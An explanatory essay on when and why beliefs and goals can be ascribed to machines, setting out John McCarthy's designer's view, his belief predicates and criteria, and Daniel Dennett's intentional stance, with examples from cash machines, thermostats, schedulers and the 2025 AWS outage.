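# Ascribing beliefs to machines: John McCarthy's designer's view and Daniel Dennett's intentional stance

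## What does it mean to ascribe a belief to a machine?

To ascribe a belief to a machine is to say that it believes something, based on its structure, situation or behaviour. People do this daily when they say that a phone thinks it is in another time zone, or that a chess program wants to trade queens. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century over when such descriptions are correct and what they are useful for. Two of the fullest answers come from John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 and received the Turing Award in 1971.

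McCarthy opened *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an article for general readers, with remarks that people make to and about machines. In one, a customer who deposited money that morning can't get any from a cash machine. He says that it thinks he doesn't have enough because it doesn't yet know about the deposit.

A listener learns from that sentence that a figure for the customer's balance, stored somewhere in the bank's equipment, is too low because the record of the deposit has not arrived. Once it arrives the machine will probably pay, so the customer can wait, or go inside and show a receipt. The listener can understand all this without knowing how the machine works.

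McCarthy argued that a statement about a machine's beliefs does not abbreviate any single fact about the machine. His example was the remark that a dog wants to go out. There are many ways of telling that a dog wants to go out, so the remark does not abbreviate any one thing the dog did. Nor does it abbreviate a particular prediction, or a statement about the dog's nervous system, of which the speaker knows next to nothing. The remark is useful because it is connected with all of these, and because it matches what people say about one another. The speaker need not hold that the dog knows it is a dog, or that it could put together the thought "I want to go out". In the same way, McCarthy wrote, nobody has to suppose that the thought "there's no money in his account" passes through a cash machine. The designers built the machine to act as if it knew such things, and a customer who wants cash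 does well to treat it accordingly.

### Beliefs, goals, states and programs

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude we have when we regard something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). A belief need not involve reflection or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. What a person regards as true is the content of the belief, and it can be true or false. Two people can have different attitudes to the same content. For example, one may fear that the bank is shut while the other believes it.

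A goal is a state of affairs that a person or machine acts to bring about. Beliefs and goals differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If the customer believes that his deposit has gone through and it hasn't, he is mistaken and should change his mind. If he only wants it to have gone through, he has made no mistake and would like the world to change. This test applies fairly well to the cash machine. If the bank's figure is £40 and the account really holds £240, the figure is wrong and should be corrected. By contrast, the machine acts to keep its payments in line with the rule that it pays out no more than the balance. This is one reason to compare the figure with a belief and the rule with a goal.

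Beliefs and goals both have intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something, not being done on purpose. The modern use of the word goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. A belief can be about a thing that does not exist, such as El Dorado. It also matters how a belief picks out its object. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used this as a working test, counting an expression as intentional if exchanging two names for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. For example, if account 4417 belongs to the bank manager's brother, a cash machine may "think" that account 4417 is nearly empty without "thinking" that the manager's brother is short of money, because nothing in the machine relates to the manager or his family.

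A machine's state is everything about its internal condition at a given moment that affects what it will do next. In a computer, this is mostly the contents of memory. A program is the set of instructions that determines how the state changes, and what the machine outputs, when it receives an input. The customer's complaint about the cash machine concerns its state, because the machine ran the same program yesterday, when he had no complaint. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) generalized this point, holding that an ascription carries information only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from other states it has had or might have, or from the states of other machines.

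The state is harder to specify for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and it builds an answer by choosing one piece after another. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are fixed by training and used in this computation. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once, such as the conversation so far. Imagine that the customer tells his bank's chatbot that he made a deposit this morning. The weights don't change, and another customer's conversation uses the same weights but contains no trace of the deposit. So someone who says that the chatbot "knows about the deposit" can only mean the weights together with this one conversation. Such a combination of trained weights and a particular text in the context window is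 an instance of the model, and some beliefs that could be ascribed to one instance would be false of another.

### Behaviour, structure and interpretation

Whether the customer's sentence is literally true depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have tried to explain belief in terms of behaviour, internal structure, and the success of an interpretation.

On the behavioural account, a belief is a disposition to behave in certain ways. To believe that it is raining is to be ready to take an umbrella, to say yes if asked, and to show surprise at a dry pavement. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the classic source, though Ryle fits the account only loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes him as "arguably" one of its more liberal proponents, who also include dispositions to feel and think. On this account, the cash machine believes that the customer lacks the money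 if it is disposed to refuse him and to print a low balance when he asks for his balance.

An old objection, which the encyclopedia traces to Roderick Chisholm in 1957, is that the same belief goes with very different behaviour. A man who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also believes that umbrellas keep the water off and wants to stay dry. Any list of the behaviour that goes with a belief therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires, which the list was supposed to define. The same difficulty arises on a small scale with the cash machine. It will also refuse the customer when it has run out of banknotes or when someone has reported his card stolen, whatever it "thinks" about his balance.

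McCarthy also objected to defining mental qualities by behaviour, from the point of view of someone who builds programs. One mental quality can keep another from showing, as when someone thinks you are stupid but is too polite to say so. He asked his readers to imagine a determined behaviourist trying to understand an electronic computer. The behaviourist would fail if he tried to define each of its properties by what it does. He would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure together before he had predictions to compare with experiment. McCarthy thought that, for artificial intelligence, the decisive argument came from design. A programmer who wants a certain behaviour builds certain mental qualities into the structure of the program. But those qualities are only one of many ways to get the behaviour, and the behaviour does not always result, so it cannot be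 what defines them.

On the structural account, a belief is a state inside the believer. McCarthy's example of a philosopher who sought such an account was David Armstrong, whose *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) identifies mental states with states of the brain. On this account, the cash machine believes the customer lacks the money if it contains a record to that effect, which deposits and withdrawals alter and which the program consults before releasing any notes. The record's causes and effects matter as much as its presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Armstrong as a functionalist, someone for whom a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it causes in turn, not because of a particular arrangement of tissue. It compares a belief to a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel, magnetic or optical, provided it does the right things when a computer uses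 it. McCarthy agreed with the general programme of defining mental qualities through states of the brain, but judged Armstrong's methods too weak even for defining the properties of computer programs.

A structural account also raises the question of what "it" refers to in the customer's sentence. A bank ordinarily keeps its balances on a central computer, which the cash machine queries. If having the belief means containing the record, the believer is the bank's system as a whole, and the cash machine is only the part that deals with the customer. A behavioural account can ascribe the belief to the cash machine itself.

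One objection to all structural accounts is that behaviour ought to be enough for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Although nobody knows what is in his head, it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points.

The interpretive account is Dennett's, and the philosopher Donald Davidson also held a version of it. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) held that a system believes something if that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour, where the interpreter treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance and distinguished it from predicting behaviour from a system's physics or its design. On this account, the cash machine believes that the customer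 lacks the money if that belief, along with the goal of paying out only what accounts will cover, predicts its behaviour well enough.

Dennett's account resembles the behavioural account in that the interpreter need not look inside the machine. But a behaviourist tries to define each belief by its own list of behaviour, and so faces Chisholm's objection, while Dennett's interpreter ascribes beliefs and goals together and judges the whole set by its predictions. Dennett does not consider it a defect that beliefs and goals depend on each other, and had already written in 1971 that the circularity was "no accident".

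This raises the question of whether belief depends on the observer. Dennett described two opposing views. In the first, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether he has caught a virus, because observers are guessing at a fact inside him. In the second, it is more like asking whether he has style or talent, and the answer depends largely on the interests of the person asking. Dennett drew on both, claiming that belief is perfectly objective but that only someone who adopts the predictive strategy can discern it. His critics mainly dispute whether this combination is coherent.

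### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy asked two separate questions without waiting for philosophers to agree on what belief is: whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate, and whether it is useful. He defined an ascription as legitimate when it gives a listener the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or its past or future behavior, or helps them repair or improve it.

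The customer's sentence is clearly useful. We can test whether it is also legitimate by imagining a clerk in the machine's place. If the customer said the same words about the clerk, a listener would gather that the clerk has the wrong figure because no one has told him of the deposit, and that he would pay if he had the right one. All of this is also true of the machine. A stricter listener might take "thinks" to imply more about a clerk, for instance that he understands what money is, and the machine does not meet that standard.

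McCarthy dealt with this difficulty by ascribing mental qualities, his general term for beliefs, goals, knowledge, intentions and the like, one at a time "instead of bundling them in a concept of mind". He thought that the machines of his day had few such qualities and that different machines had different ones. A machine may have beliefs but no beliefs about its beliefs. He said he would not try to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities", but in return he meant to be conservative about the conditions for each quality. This policy is reasonable for an engineer, who has to describe machines that do only some of what people do. It will not persuade anyone who thinks that having one belief requires having many related ones, so that a machine that understands nothing about money cannot have a belief about a bank balance.

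An ascription can pass one of the tests and do poorly on the other. McCarthy maintained, partly to provoke, that one can legitimately say a simple thermostat believes the room is too cold, though he granted that nobody needs to say so to understand thermostats. The opposite case is a driver who says that his car hates cold mornings. The remark may be useful because it prompts him to leave ten minutes early, but "hates" conveys none of the information about the car that it would convey about a person. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars at all, although they are more complicated than thermostats. He thought it was just silly for a man to shout that his computer terminal hates him and then hit it. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he approved of describing machines in human terms only when this conveys something that can't be expressed as conveniently another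 way.

McCarthy wrote that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for human beings. He also noted that it is most straightforward for machines whose structure is known, such as thermostats and operating systems, but most useful for things whose structure is largely unknown.

### From Carnap's robot to Dennett's true believers

The question predates McCarthy's and Dennett's work on it. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1956), the logician Rudolf Carnap discussed the concept of intension for a robot. A word's intension is, roughly, the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply. An investigator could watch a robot's responses or study how it is built to try to find out what it means by a word. Carnap thought studying its construction was the more powerful method wherever it was possible, and McCarthy later quoted him in support of structural definitions. Hilary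 Putnam argued in "Minds and Machines" (1961) that the classical problems about mind and body are just as acute for machines as for people. According to McCarthy, Putnam did not try to solve them for machines.

Dennett's "Intentional Systems" followed in 1971. His main example was a chess-playing computer so complex that an opponent can best predict its moves by working out which would be most rational. He called doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs misplaced, because his definition of an intentional system required only that one can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. The predictions are the same if one calls these beliefs "belief-analogues" or "information complexes" instead.

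McCarthy's paper appeared in 1979, first as a Stanford memo and then in a volume edited by Martin Ringle. Its drafts date back to 1976. McCarthy found Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines very similar to his own, but said that his paper emphasized criteria for ascribing particular qualities to particular machines.

Dennett had earlier set aside the question of whether something "really" has beliefs, but he addressed it in "True Believers" (1981), a lecture given at Oxford. He argued that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and abundantly by taking the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. In 1983, McCarthy explained Dennett's three stances to general readers and listed the lecture as further reading.

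## Why ascribe beliefs to a program whose code can be read?

A customer may say that a cash machine "thinks" something because he doesn't know how it works, but a programmer may have the complete listing of its program. McCarthy himself raised the objection that someone with the listing never needs the concept of belief. The program's structure determines what it will do in any environment, so she can find out by simulating the program and its environment.

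McCarthy accepted that a program's behavior can in principle be worked out from its code. But he gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs anyway, all about what people can find out and use in practice.

### McCarthy's six reasons

A program's code shows what it would do from any given state, but not which state it is in now. Suppose the customer whose deposit hasn't registered is the engineer who wrote the bank's software. She may know the code by heart, but she can't read the computer's memory from the street. She knows only that she paid in £200 this morning and that the machine has refused her. Countless memory states fit those facts, and she can't tell which is the actual one. "It doesn't know about my deposit yet" expresses what she knows without specifying the state.

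Simulation may also be impractical. McCarthy remarked that it might be a billion times too slow, so that simulating one second of the program's activity would take almost 32 years. We may not know the initial conditions of the environment, or have its laws in a form we can use. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold. The owner can predict a cold bed without knowing the air currents in the bedroom or the temperature of its walls, which a simulation would need.

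Ascribing beliefs can also lead to general statements that no finite number of simulations would establish. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a robot that lifts rubble off a trapped person until its sensors indicate that the area is clear. The researchers proved that if the robot believes a human is at a certain position, it will eventually form an intention to free the human. They could not prove that it will eventually believe the human is free, because the area may never become clear. Their proof covers the robot's choices given its beliefs, whatever happens at the site, so they didn't need to simulate different sites. However, the robot's program was already organized around beliefs and intentions. Researchers can also prove general statements about code without mentioning beliefs, for example that a sorting program always leaves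 a list in order. McCarthy claimed only that ascribing beliefs "may allow" such statements.

A program's beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of its listing. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a processor used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines, accurate down to each of its 3,510 transistors, and ran three video games on it. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the processor's state, which they analysed with standard methods from neuroscience. For example, they disabled the transistors one at a time. This made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped only one game in some others. The transistors that stopped only one game carry out simple functions, such as addition, that the game happened to need, so none of them is a "Donkey Kong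 transistor". The methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the processor handles information, which electrical engineering students learn in terms of registers and instructions. The experiment shows that someone can have all the details of a machine and still not understand it. It supports McCarthy only by analogy, because the engineering explanation doesn't include beliefs and a listing is much easier to read than a record of voltages.

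The beliefs and goals we ascribe to a program are also likely to be close to what its designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. McCarthy noted that people can often diagnose a fault as a false belief, and then look at the program only closely enough to see how it represents that belief and what caused it. The October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud computing business can be described this way, although AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* does not mention beliefs. Several copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of a database service according to plans that another program kept issuing. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy was then unusually delayed, and a second copy applied a much newer plan in the meantime. The delayed copy, which still had the now false belief that its plan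 was newer, overwrote this with its old plan. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan because it was out of date, which left the service with no addresses.

We can describe the fault by saying that the delayed copy still believed its plan was the newest. A programmer who starts from this diagnosis knows what to look for in the code. The program represented the belief by the result of its check, and it kept the false belief because it didn't repeat the check after the delay.

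McCarthy's last reason is that the difference between two programs may best be expressed as a difference in belief. One bank's cash machine might let a customer withdraw a morning deposit at noon, while another bank's refuses until the next day. The two programs might be in different languages and have no line in common, so comparing the listings would turn up differences everywhere. The difference that matters to customers is that one bank's system knows about deposits at once and the other only the next day.

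### Metaphysical and epistemological adequacy

McCarthy called these reasons epistemological because they arise from limits on our ability to acquire knowledge, predict things with it and generalize from it. Ten years earlier, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) had defined metaphysical, epistemological and heuristic adequacy for representations of the world. McCarthy's case for ascribing beliefs does not depend on heuristic adequacy, which they proposed only tentatively and which concerns whether a language can express the reasoning that goes into solving a problem. A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts we are interested in. One example is a representation of the world as a collection of particles with forces between each pair. A representation is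 epistemologically adequate for a particular person or machine if they can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. The particle representation is not epistemologically adequate, because nobody can use it to express the fact that John is at home.

McCarthy's example in 1979 was a cup of hot coffee in front of a robot with a television camera. The coffee consists of molecules, each with a position and a velocity. But a robot that could represent fluids only in this way couldn't record what its camera shows, since the camera doesn't give the position of any molecule. McCarthy added that the equations of fluid dynamics wouldn't help either, because they describe how density, velocity, temperature and pressure vary from point to point in the liquid, and the camera doesn't supply those values. The robot needs to be able to represent something like "the cup is nearly full", which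 is compatible with an enormous number of arrangements of molecules.

McCarthy and Hayes considered representing a person as an automaton, a device that moves from one internal state to another according to fixed rules. They thought it might take 2 to the power of 10 billion states, a number about three billion digits long, to represent someone's knowledge this way. They found the representation useful for analysing concepts such as "can" and "causes". Their most serious objection to it was that we never know a person well enough to list their internal states.

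A computer's program listing and the full contents of its memory are a metaphysically adequate description of it, but not an epistemologically adequate one for the engineer in the street. McCarthy said his 1979 paper could be summarized as arguing that we need mental concepts to represent the facts we have about machines, especially future intelligent ones, in an epistemologically adequate way. This need depends on who is observing the machine and what they can access. If the engineer went back to her office and opened the customer records, she could simply say that the deposit was missing from a certain file.

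### The house that was too hot upstairs

McCarthy illustrated diagnosis with the heating in his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs signaled a central system to turn the hot water to each area on or off. Another thermostat turned the furnace on and off to keep the central reservoir of water at the right temperature. When it became too hot upstairs, McCarthy considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold.

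These hypotheses can be tested without taking anything apart. If the upstairs thermostat had the false belief, it would still be calling for heat when an ordinary thermometer showed that the room was too warm. If the furnace thermostat had it, the water in the reservoir would be hotter than its setting. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A plumber found that the controller had tried to turn off the water, but a valve was stuck.

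In the meantime the family turned off the whole system, let the house cool, and then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy pointed out that the system was physically capable of doing this itself, but there was no reason to ascribe to it the knowledge that it couldn't turn off the water. It therefore could not report the problem or allow for it. He took this as a guide to designing a more advanced system, which would know whether its actions had succeeded and would report and adapt to any failures.

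A critic could describe the whole episode without mentioning beliefs, by saying that either a sensor was reading too low or a signal went out and the valve didn't close. For equipment this simple, this description is just as good, as McCarthy granted for thermostats. He also wrote that a brief account of a machine's state may require mental qualities "or qualities isomorphic to them", meaning qualities with the same structure under other names.

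Mental terms are harder to avoid when describing the more elaborate climate controller that McCarthy imagined in 1983, which knows each family member's preferences and detects who is in the room. Someone who finds the room too hot might suspect a stuck valve, though the controller ought to complain if a valve sticks. Or the controller might be keeping the room warm in case Grandpa comes in, because it regards him as more important. It might have mistaken the person for Grandpa, or forgotten what climate the person likes. A child who couldn't read the technical appendix could understand these possibilities and ask someone to tell the controller that Grandpa isn't there.

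### The job that would not run

A time-sharing system is a program that lets many people use one computer at once. McCarthy noted that such systems often stay in use for years while people who didn't write them make small changes. He imagined a user complaining that the system won't run his program. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, persistently believes that he has just run it, or believes that he has used up his quota of computer resources or that his program needs something unavailable.

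McCarthy said that testing such hypotheses often takes surprisingly little understanding of how the system works inside. If the system might not have the user's request, he can submit the program again. If it believes that he has just run, it should keep letting other people go ahead of him however long he waits. If it believes that his quota is exhausted, it should also refuse to run a trivial program for him, and raising the quota should fix the problem. If it believes that a tape drive is unavailable, it should accept a version of the program that doesn't ask for one.

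Once one of these beliefs explains the refusal, the next step is to check whether that belief is true. If the user has exhausted his quota, the system is working properly and he needs to ask for more time. Someone needs to read the code only if he hasn't, to find out where the system records his usage and how the record went wrong.

Schedulers on today's shared computers display similar reasons. Sigma2's *Job States*, a help page for users of Norway's national supercomputers, lists common reasons why a job is waiting, such as a hold placed by the user, other jobs with higher priority, too few hours left on the quota, or a required computer that is down or reserved. SchedMD's *Job Reason Codes* says that a job may be waiting for several reasons, but the scheduler displays only the one it encountered. So a job may still not start after the user obtains more hours.

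A displayed reason is also only as accurate as the records it is based on. During the Amazon outage, customers who tried to start new virtual computers received the error "insufficient capacity". The physical servers were still there, and virtual computers already running on them kept running. But the management system treated a server as available only if it held a current lease on that server, a record it had to renew by checking the server every few minutes. These checks depended on the database that had failed, so the leases gradually expired. In McCarthy's terms, the system falsely believed that it had no room for new virtual computers.

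This diagnosis would have stopped a customer from concluding that Amazon had run out of computers, but it was not enough to repair the system. When the database recovered, so many leases needed renewing that they timed out before the work was complete, and the retries added to the queue. To fix this, AWS engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart some of the management machines, which required knowing how the system worked.

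### Beliefs compared with other levels of description

McCarthy suggested that we may have the same general reason for ascribing any higher level of organization to a system. A transistor's chemical composition and electric fields determine how it behaves in a circuit. Engineers combine a few transistors into a logic gate, whose inputs determine its output, and combine gates into a computer that obeys a set of basic instructions. Programmers write in languages that hide those instructions.

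At each of these levels, people can ignore the levels below as long as the hardware works. The values at that level completely determine what happens there, so a programmer doesn't have to consider individual gates to know what a program will print.

Belief descriptions are incomplete. McCarthy wrote that when we ascribe mental structure to people, or goals to a society, we "always get highly incomplete systems". We can't fully predict behaviour from observations and laws at the mental level, even if the underlying behaviour is completely determined. For example, if a time-sharing system believes that a user's quota is exhausted, we can predict that it will refuse his job, but not how long the refusal will take to appear or what will happen if part of the memory fails. Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, later treated knowledge as a computer level in its own right.

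Someone with the program's code, its current state, a full description of its environment and unlimited computing speed could predict everything it does without ascribing beliefs to it, and would avoid the errors that belief descriptions allow. Several of the six reasons would also justify other kinds of simplified description, such as a flowchart. The six reasons are grounds for thinking that ascribing beliefs is useful to people with limited information, but they don't establish that a machine has beliefs in whatever further sense the critic means.

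However, the critic can't dismiss beliefs just because a complete simulation could do without them. If brains obey physical laws, a complete enough simulation of a person could do without them too, yet few people would conclude that it is a mistake to say what their friends believe. The engineer also couldn't learn everything she wants to know from a simulation alone. A perfect simulation of the bank would reproduce the machine's refusal to pay her, but to recognize the refusal as a mistake, she would still have to treat one number in the simulated memory as the bank's record of her money and compare it with what she had paid in.

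## How does a designer decide what counts as a machine's belief?

The engineer outside the bank is describing an existing system when she says that the bank's system doesn't know about her deposit. When she designed it, she had to decide what it could know about deposits, how it would find out and what it would do with the knowledge. McCarthy came to the concept of belief mainly through design decisions like these. In the closing section of his 1979 paper, he wrote that his attitude to concepts like belief came from trying to decide which ways of acquiring and using beliefs lead to intelligent behaviour. He regarded this as the fundamental difference between his paper and most philosophy. He added that we discover only afterwards that ascribing beliefs also expresses much of what one intelligence can find out about another.

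One of McCarthy's recurring examples was a program that plans trips. Its designer has to decide whether the program should believe a timetable, whether it should keep believing the timetable after an airline reports a cancellation, and what it should do when it has no information about a connection. If the program never gives up an old belief, it will send people to cancelled flights, and if it can't tell when it lacks a belief, it won't call a travel agent to fill the gap. *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI*, a chapter he drafted in 1999, also describes researchers designing very simple systems in terms of the beliefs they want the systems to have, and debugging them by looking for erroneous beliefs. *Information in Artificial Intelligence* calls this general approach the designer stance.

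### The argument from design

A behavioural definition might be that the bank's system believes a customer is short of money if it is disposed to refuse him. McCarthy's "argument from design" against such definitions was that a system can have the belief without the behaviour, or the behaviour without the belief.

Suppose a bank wants its cash machines to refuse customers who have too little money. The designer could have the machine look up the customer's balance and compare it with the amount requested, or have the head office send every machine a nightly list of cards to refuse. Both designs turn away the same people on most days. But the machine with the list contains no information about balances, so a belief that a customer has only £40 plays no part in how it works.

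A machine can also have a belief without behaving accordingly. A programming error may make a machine that looks up balances skip the comparison and pay a customer whose account is empty. The programmer needs to be able to say that the machine had the right information and didn't use it, because she has to repair the comparison rather than the records. If believing that the account is empty were simply a disposition to refuse payment, the machine would never have believed it.

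A defender of behavioural definitions can reply that the two designs behave differently in some circumstances. If the customer pays in £200 at noon, the machine that looks up balances will pay him that afternoon, while the other will refuse him until it receives a new list. McCarthy granted that such replies can overcome particular difficulties, but thought that "an impression of vagueness remains".

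McCarthy also doubted that people who define things by tests take their own definitions seriously. Suppose someone defines length by a procedure involving a certain platinum bar, and a school of physicists adopts the definition. A few years later, a critic points out that it lacks some desirable property and proposes a change, which the physicists accept. If the original procedure had been what they meant by "length", they would have refused, saying that the new concept might be useful but wasn't length. McCarthy concluded that the concept of length is more stable than any such definition.

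In *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, McCarthy (1990) gave further reasons for postulating mental states that we can't observe. Biologists have advanced whenever they managed to look inside a system they had had to treat as a black box, and people who design programs that communicate rely on what is in the programs' memories. He granted that postulating hidden states makes mistakes more likely, but said that "we have to do it."

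The same notes advise designers to decide which mental states would be useful before working out how to realize them with data structures. For the bank's system, a designer might first decide that it should distinguish a customer who has paid in nothing from one whose deposit hasn't cleared. The designer would decide later whether the system keeps two figures for each account or a list of transactions. McCarthy did not want to identify mental states with machine states, because some aspects of a machine's state have nothing to do with its beliefs. If the bank moves its records to a new disk, the machine's state changes but its beliefs stay the same.

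### Belief predicates

McCarthy used a belief predicate, B(s,p), to say exactly what a machine believes. B(s,p) is true if the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. Someone who knows how a machine works can directly write a rule for when B(s,p) is true. For the bank's system, the rule might be that B(s, "the customer has £40") is true in exactly those states where the balance on his record is 40. McCarthy called this an ad hoc first-order structural definition. It is structural because it depends on the machine's state and not on its behaviour, and ad hoc because it works for only this machine.

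The sentences belong to a language that we choose for our own convenience, and the machine doesn't have to represent them in any form. This lets us describe the beliefs of dogs, corporations and operating systems without supposing that they use English. McCarthy pointed out that someone writing in English could use French sentences to state the beliefs. In *Ascriptionism* (1983), a set of drafts, he remarked that we are free to study how a dog is related to an English sentence such as "The bone is under the bush". He suggested restricting the language so that sentences can't refer to themselves in ways that lead to paradox. He also said that his paper didn't depend on treating sentences as the objects of belief, and that he had come to prefer propositions, the abstract contents that sentences in different languages can share.

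A general definition of belief would be a predicate B(W,M,s,p) that correctly determined, for every machine M in every world W, whether M believes p when it is in state s. The world matters because a machine's surroundings help determine what its states are about. For instance, a thermostat that registers a cold bedroom would register a cold greenhouse if someone moved it there.

McCarthy didn't see how to give a first-order structural definition of belief and thought it was impossible. He offered no proof, but his comments on other philosophers suggest why. Engineers can build the same information-processing system from relays, neurons or electronic gates, so physics alone doesn't reveal what the system's states represent. Davidson had argued in 1973 that nobody could define the mental qualities of an artificial man in physical terms, even knowing every detail of how it was built. McCarthy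 took this to show that mental qualities have no first-order structural definitions.

McCarthy later added that people ascribe beliefs successfully without a definition of the form "X believes Y if and only if...". A young child who says that Fido thinks the bone is in his left hand has not adopted such a definition, and would be puzzled if someone asked for one. Ascribing the belief is useful to the child because it covers more of his experience than either his memory of what Fido saw or his guess about what Fido will do next. In *Ascriptionism*, McCarthy compared this to the way physicists use entropy and momentum, which they don't observe directly, to make sense of what they do observe.

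McCarthy therefore looked for a way to judge proposed belief predicates. His second-order predicate β(W,M,B) means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. It is second-order because it applies to another predicate, B, whereas a first-order predicate applies only to things such as machines, states and sentences. "Good" means that B ascribes the beliefs we would ordinarily expect M to have, not that those beliefs are true. The rule for the bank's system is still good on the morning when the customer's recorded balance is £200 too low.

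For example, a rival rule might read the balance backwards, so that a record of 40 counts as a belief that the customer has £4. If he asks for £20, the machine pays him. Under the rival rule, it has just paid out five times what it believes he has, even though its goal is to pay no more than the balance. The payment makes sense under the original rule, which is therefore a better notion of belief for this machine. We can see that without a definition that covers all machines.

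Because β evaluates whole sets of beliefs, McCarthy needed a way to identify individual ones. He proposed that a machine believes p in state s if B(s,p) is true for every reasonably good belief predicate B. The definition should also require that at least one good B exists, a condition he didn't state. Without it, a machine with no good B would count as believing everything, because a claim about every good B is trivially true when there are none. McCarthy noted that a second-order definition can't guarantee that a good B exists.

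McCarthy conjectured that one could prove that some second-order definitions have no first-order equivalent. He also conjectured that many philosophers who argue that mental concepts don't reduce to physics are really sketching arguments that these concepts need second-order definitions.

### What makes a belief predicate good?

McCarthy gave seven criteria for a good belief predicate. They concern how a machine acquires and changes its beliefs, what it does with them, and whether those beliefs are satisfactory as a whole.

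A machine's beliefs should change in a reasonable way as its state changes. New beliefs should follow logically or plausibly from old ones, arrive as messages in some language, or be observations, which are beliefs about the environment based on the machine's inputs. Beliefs also shouldn't change too rapidly. The bank's system fits this description well, since the record of a deposit arrives as a message and the new balance follows from the old one by addition. By contrast, if a designer said the system believes it is Tuesday whenever a certain number in its memory is even, that belief might come and go thousands of times a second without any message, observation or inference to explain it.

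"Reasonable" can be defined exactly for some purposes. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats a system as if it assigned probabilities to the situations it might be in. After the system receives new sensory information, we should be able to interpret it as having the probabilities derived from its old ones by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The theory also treats the system as trying to make some goal event as probable as possible. It leaves open whether a true agent would have to meet further conditions. Its requirement for updating beliefs is stricter than McCarthy's criterion, which also allows beliefs that are merely plausible consequences of earlier ones.

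McCarthy suggested identifying some of a machine's beliefs as goals, which take the form "It would be good if...". We can then ask whether the machine "does what it believes will achieve its goals". The more of its behaviour we can explain this way, the better the belief predicate. We would also like to treat changes in the machine's internal state as changes in belief, as far as this is reasonable. Because different combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to the same action, McCarthy thought the two might need to be defined together. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, McCarthy (1996) put the point about explaining behaviour more strongly, saying that we have sufficient reason to ascribe a mental quality if it accounts for behaviour to a sufficient degree.

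In McCarthy's account, a belief predicate assigns beliefs to a machine's states, and the machine's behaviour is evidence about which predicate is good. The account is therefore not a behavioural definition of belief. Once we have accepted the rule for the bank's system, it follows that the faulty cash machine had the right belief about the balance on the day it paid out anyway.

If a machine produces sentences that we can interpret as assertions, those assertions should be among its beliefs, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. Ideally, we can also explain its assertions as ways of achieving its goals. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy imagined someone complaining that a store's billing computer wants him to pay and intends to frighten him with threatening letters. Suppose a letter announces legal action next week, but nothing in the system could start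 any. We could ascribe to the computer the false belief that legal action is coming, or the goal of getting paid by making empty threats. If it sends the same letter to everyone whose bill is a month late and never checks whether legal action has begun, the second explanation fits better. The exception for lying could let someone defend a bad belief predicate by dismissing any contrary assertion as a lie, but he would have to keep ascribing extra goals to the machine, which counts against him under the criterion of economy.

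The remaining criteria apply to the machine's beliefs as a set. The set should include sufficiently "obvious" consequences of some of its members. If the bank's system believes that a customer has £40, it should also believe that he has less than £50, but it need not believe everything that follows from its beliefs. The beliefs should also be as consistent as possible. McCarthy acknowledged that logicians regard a set of sentences as either consistent or not, but he thought we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people. He hoped these beliefs would at least have areas of consistency, and he considered it especially important to avoid contradictions in a machine's purely analytic beliefs, such as those about arithmetic.

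Sometimes a designer will also want to ascribe introspective beliefs to a program, such as the belief that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston. McCarthy's simplest example of introspection was a program that checks whether it has a piece of information and asks for it if not. A trip planner needs such beliefs to know when to call the travel agent, but a cash machine may not need any.

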